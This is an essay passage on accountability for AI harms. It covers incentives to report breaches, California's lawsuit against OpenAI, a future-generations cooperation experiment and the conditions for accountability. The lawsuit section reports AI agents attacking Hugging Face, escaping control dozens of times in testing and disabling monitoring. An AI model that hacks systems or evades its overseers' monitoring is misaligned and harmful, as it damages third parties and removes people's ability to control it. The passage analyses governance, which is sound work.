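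Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This makes sense, because a company that expects the same fine either way has little reason to confess. Let f be the fine for a breach the company reports, F the fine for one it conceals, and d the chance that someone else discovers a concealed breach. A company that cares only about fines will report when

f < d × F.

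If Australia discovered 5% of concealed breaches and fined the company $20 million for each one it discovered, the fine for a reported breach would have to stay below $1 million for companies to have a financial reason to report. That may be too little to make them test more carefully. If Australia could discover half of concealed breaches, it could fine companies up to $10 million for breaches they report and still expect them to report. Even with a duty to report, Australia therefore needs to detect breaches independently, which it failed to do in June.

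### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over incidents including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the farmer in Kenya, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the power to demand documents by subpoena and ask a judge to order changes. The *California Attorney General's Office's Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state's lawyers think they are true but do not claim to know them at first hand.

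| Claim | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI accepts this |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to its investigators |
| OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged |
| The attack was the predictable result of putting growth before safety | Alleged |
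| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively |
| OpenAI broke California law | Alleged; no court has ruled |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

California did not get what it wanted from OpenAI even with a subpoena. California says the company replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state can ask a judge to compel a better answer, whereas the Australian government could only complain about a slow or thin one.

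The fines would probably be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order to change how the company works.

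Bonta represents the people of California, who have mixed interests in the case. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gave the state a financial reason not to sue. Its decision to sue anyway is some evidence that it isn't protecting the industry, though a politician can also gain from taking on an unpopular company.

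A court order that made OpenAI isolate its tests properly would protect computers everywhere, including those of Australians, who cannot vote for Bonta. But California decides which harms to stress. Its complaint refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", and IBTimes UK reports that it cites Australian government websites. If the Medicare portal is one of these databases, California has described the breach as more serious than Australia's own government did, since Albanese called the portal's data non-sensitive. Neither government is a neutral source, since California wants to win its case and Australia may have wanted to reassure its citizens.

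OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring and models that were becoming harder to supervise. The objection is no defence if OpenAI broke the law, but if a company's published admissions help the state to sue it while rivals that disclose less avoid being sued, other companies will publish less. California could reduce this incentive by demanding the same information from every large developer.

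### People who are not yet born

A government acting for people abroad can ask them what they want, but it can't ask people who will live in 2150, who also can't reward or punish anyone alive today. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues used an experiment with participants recruited online to study how to protect people in this position.

A "generation" of five players shared a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Each player earned the most by taking 20, and later players had no way to stop them.

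When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource. Most of the damage came from a minority who took far more than their share. Suppose each of five players can take 10 without exhausting the pool. If three take 10 and the other two take 20, the total is 70, which is over the limit of 50. The three who held back end up with less, and the pool is still exhausted.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. With the same five players, the median is 10, so the total is 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted consistently preserved the pool. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy minority. It also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did, because they no longer had to fear their sacrifice would be wasted.

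The vote preserved the resource when it bound all five players, but not when it bound only three. If the two unbound players took 20 each, the other three could take only 10 in total, or about 3 each, without destroying the resource. Few people will accept so little while others take six times as much.

A voluntary safety agreement among AI companies has a similar weakness, because one company that ignores it can cause a disaster and win customers from those that comply. A national law binds every company within its reach, but developers in other countries may still be unbound, like the two free players.

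Voting worked in the experiment because most players were already willing to give up some money for strangers, so the result doesn't show that voting makes people care about the future. If three members of a group had been greedy, they would have voted to take 20 each, and the other two would have had to do the same, which would have destroyed the pool. Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI development, but most of them are probably thinking of their own safety as well as their descendants'.

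The five players in the experiment also knew exactly where the limit was, whereas nobody knows where it is for AI. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Restraint is also not always best for future people, who might benefit from medicines that AI helped to discover sooner. A legislature that wanted to protect them would have to settle these disputes before it could set a limit, while AI companies lobbied it throughout.

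### Conditions for accountability at a distance

In discussing the UN Security Council, *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* emphasises two conditions for accountability: information and the ability to impose sanctions. Bovens's definition adds standing, the right to demand an answer. When affected people can't act for themselves, they also need a surrogate with a reason to act.

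| Case | Information | Standing | Sanction | Surrogate's reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Late, and only because OpenAI volunteered it | Government and parliament could ask questions, but OpenAI had no duty to report | Little beyond bad publicity | Public anger, weakened by the government's own embarrassment |
| California's lawsuit | Partial, according to the state | Strong: subpoenas and a court case | Possible, but no court has ruled | Public safety and votes, against the state's income from AI |
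| Factory inspections for distant buyers | Partial, since some auditors report fewer violations than others | Buyers can insist on an inspection | Buyers can stop ordering | Fear of losing customers in a scandal |
| Binding vote in the experiment | Complete | Present players could vote, but future ones could not | None needed | Most voters' concern for strangers |

In the Medicare case, better information alone would probably not have led to a penalty. The government knew by late September what had happened and who was responsible, yet nobody had reported a crime to the police by the time they answered the inquiry. California has standing and a possible sanction, but it says it still lacks information, so its dispute over the subpoenas matters. The factory buyers can meet all four conditions and still achieve little if they don't follow up on what their auditors find.

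The experiment doesn't fit the list so well, because the voters protected future players without being accountable to them. Nobody had to justify a vote or face a penalty for it. The voters succeeded because the rule stopped anyone from taking too much. When harm can't be undone, the power to prevent it matters more than the power to punish whoever caused it.

Australia's planned regulator could have information from mandatory reports and its own tests, and the authority to question and fine developers. To protect people from irreversible harm, it would also need the power to stop a dangerous test or release before it happens. It might still lack a reason to use that power to protect the farmer in Kenya. Australian voters would pay for the regulator and could press their government to change it, so it would answer to them and not to her. Parliament could give it a legal duty to consider harm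 to people abroad and to future generations, and require it to publish its reasons for letting a risky project go ahead. Courts or campaigners could then challenge those reasons, even though the people at risk could not.
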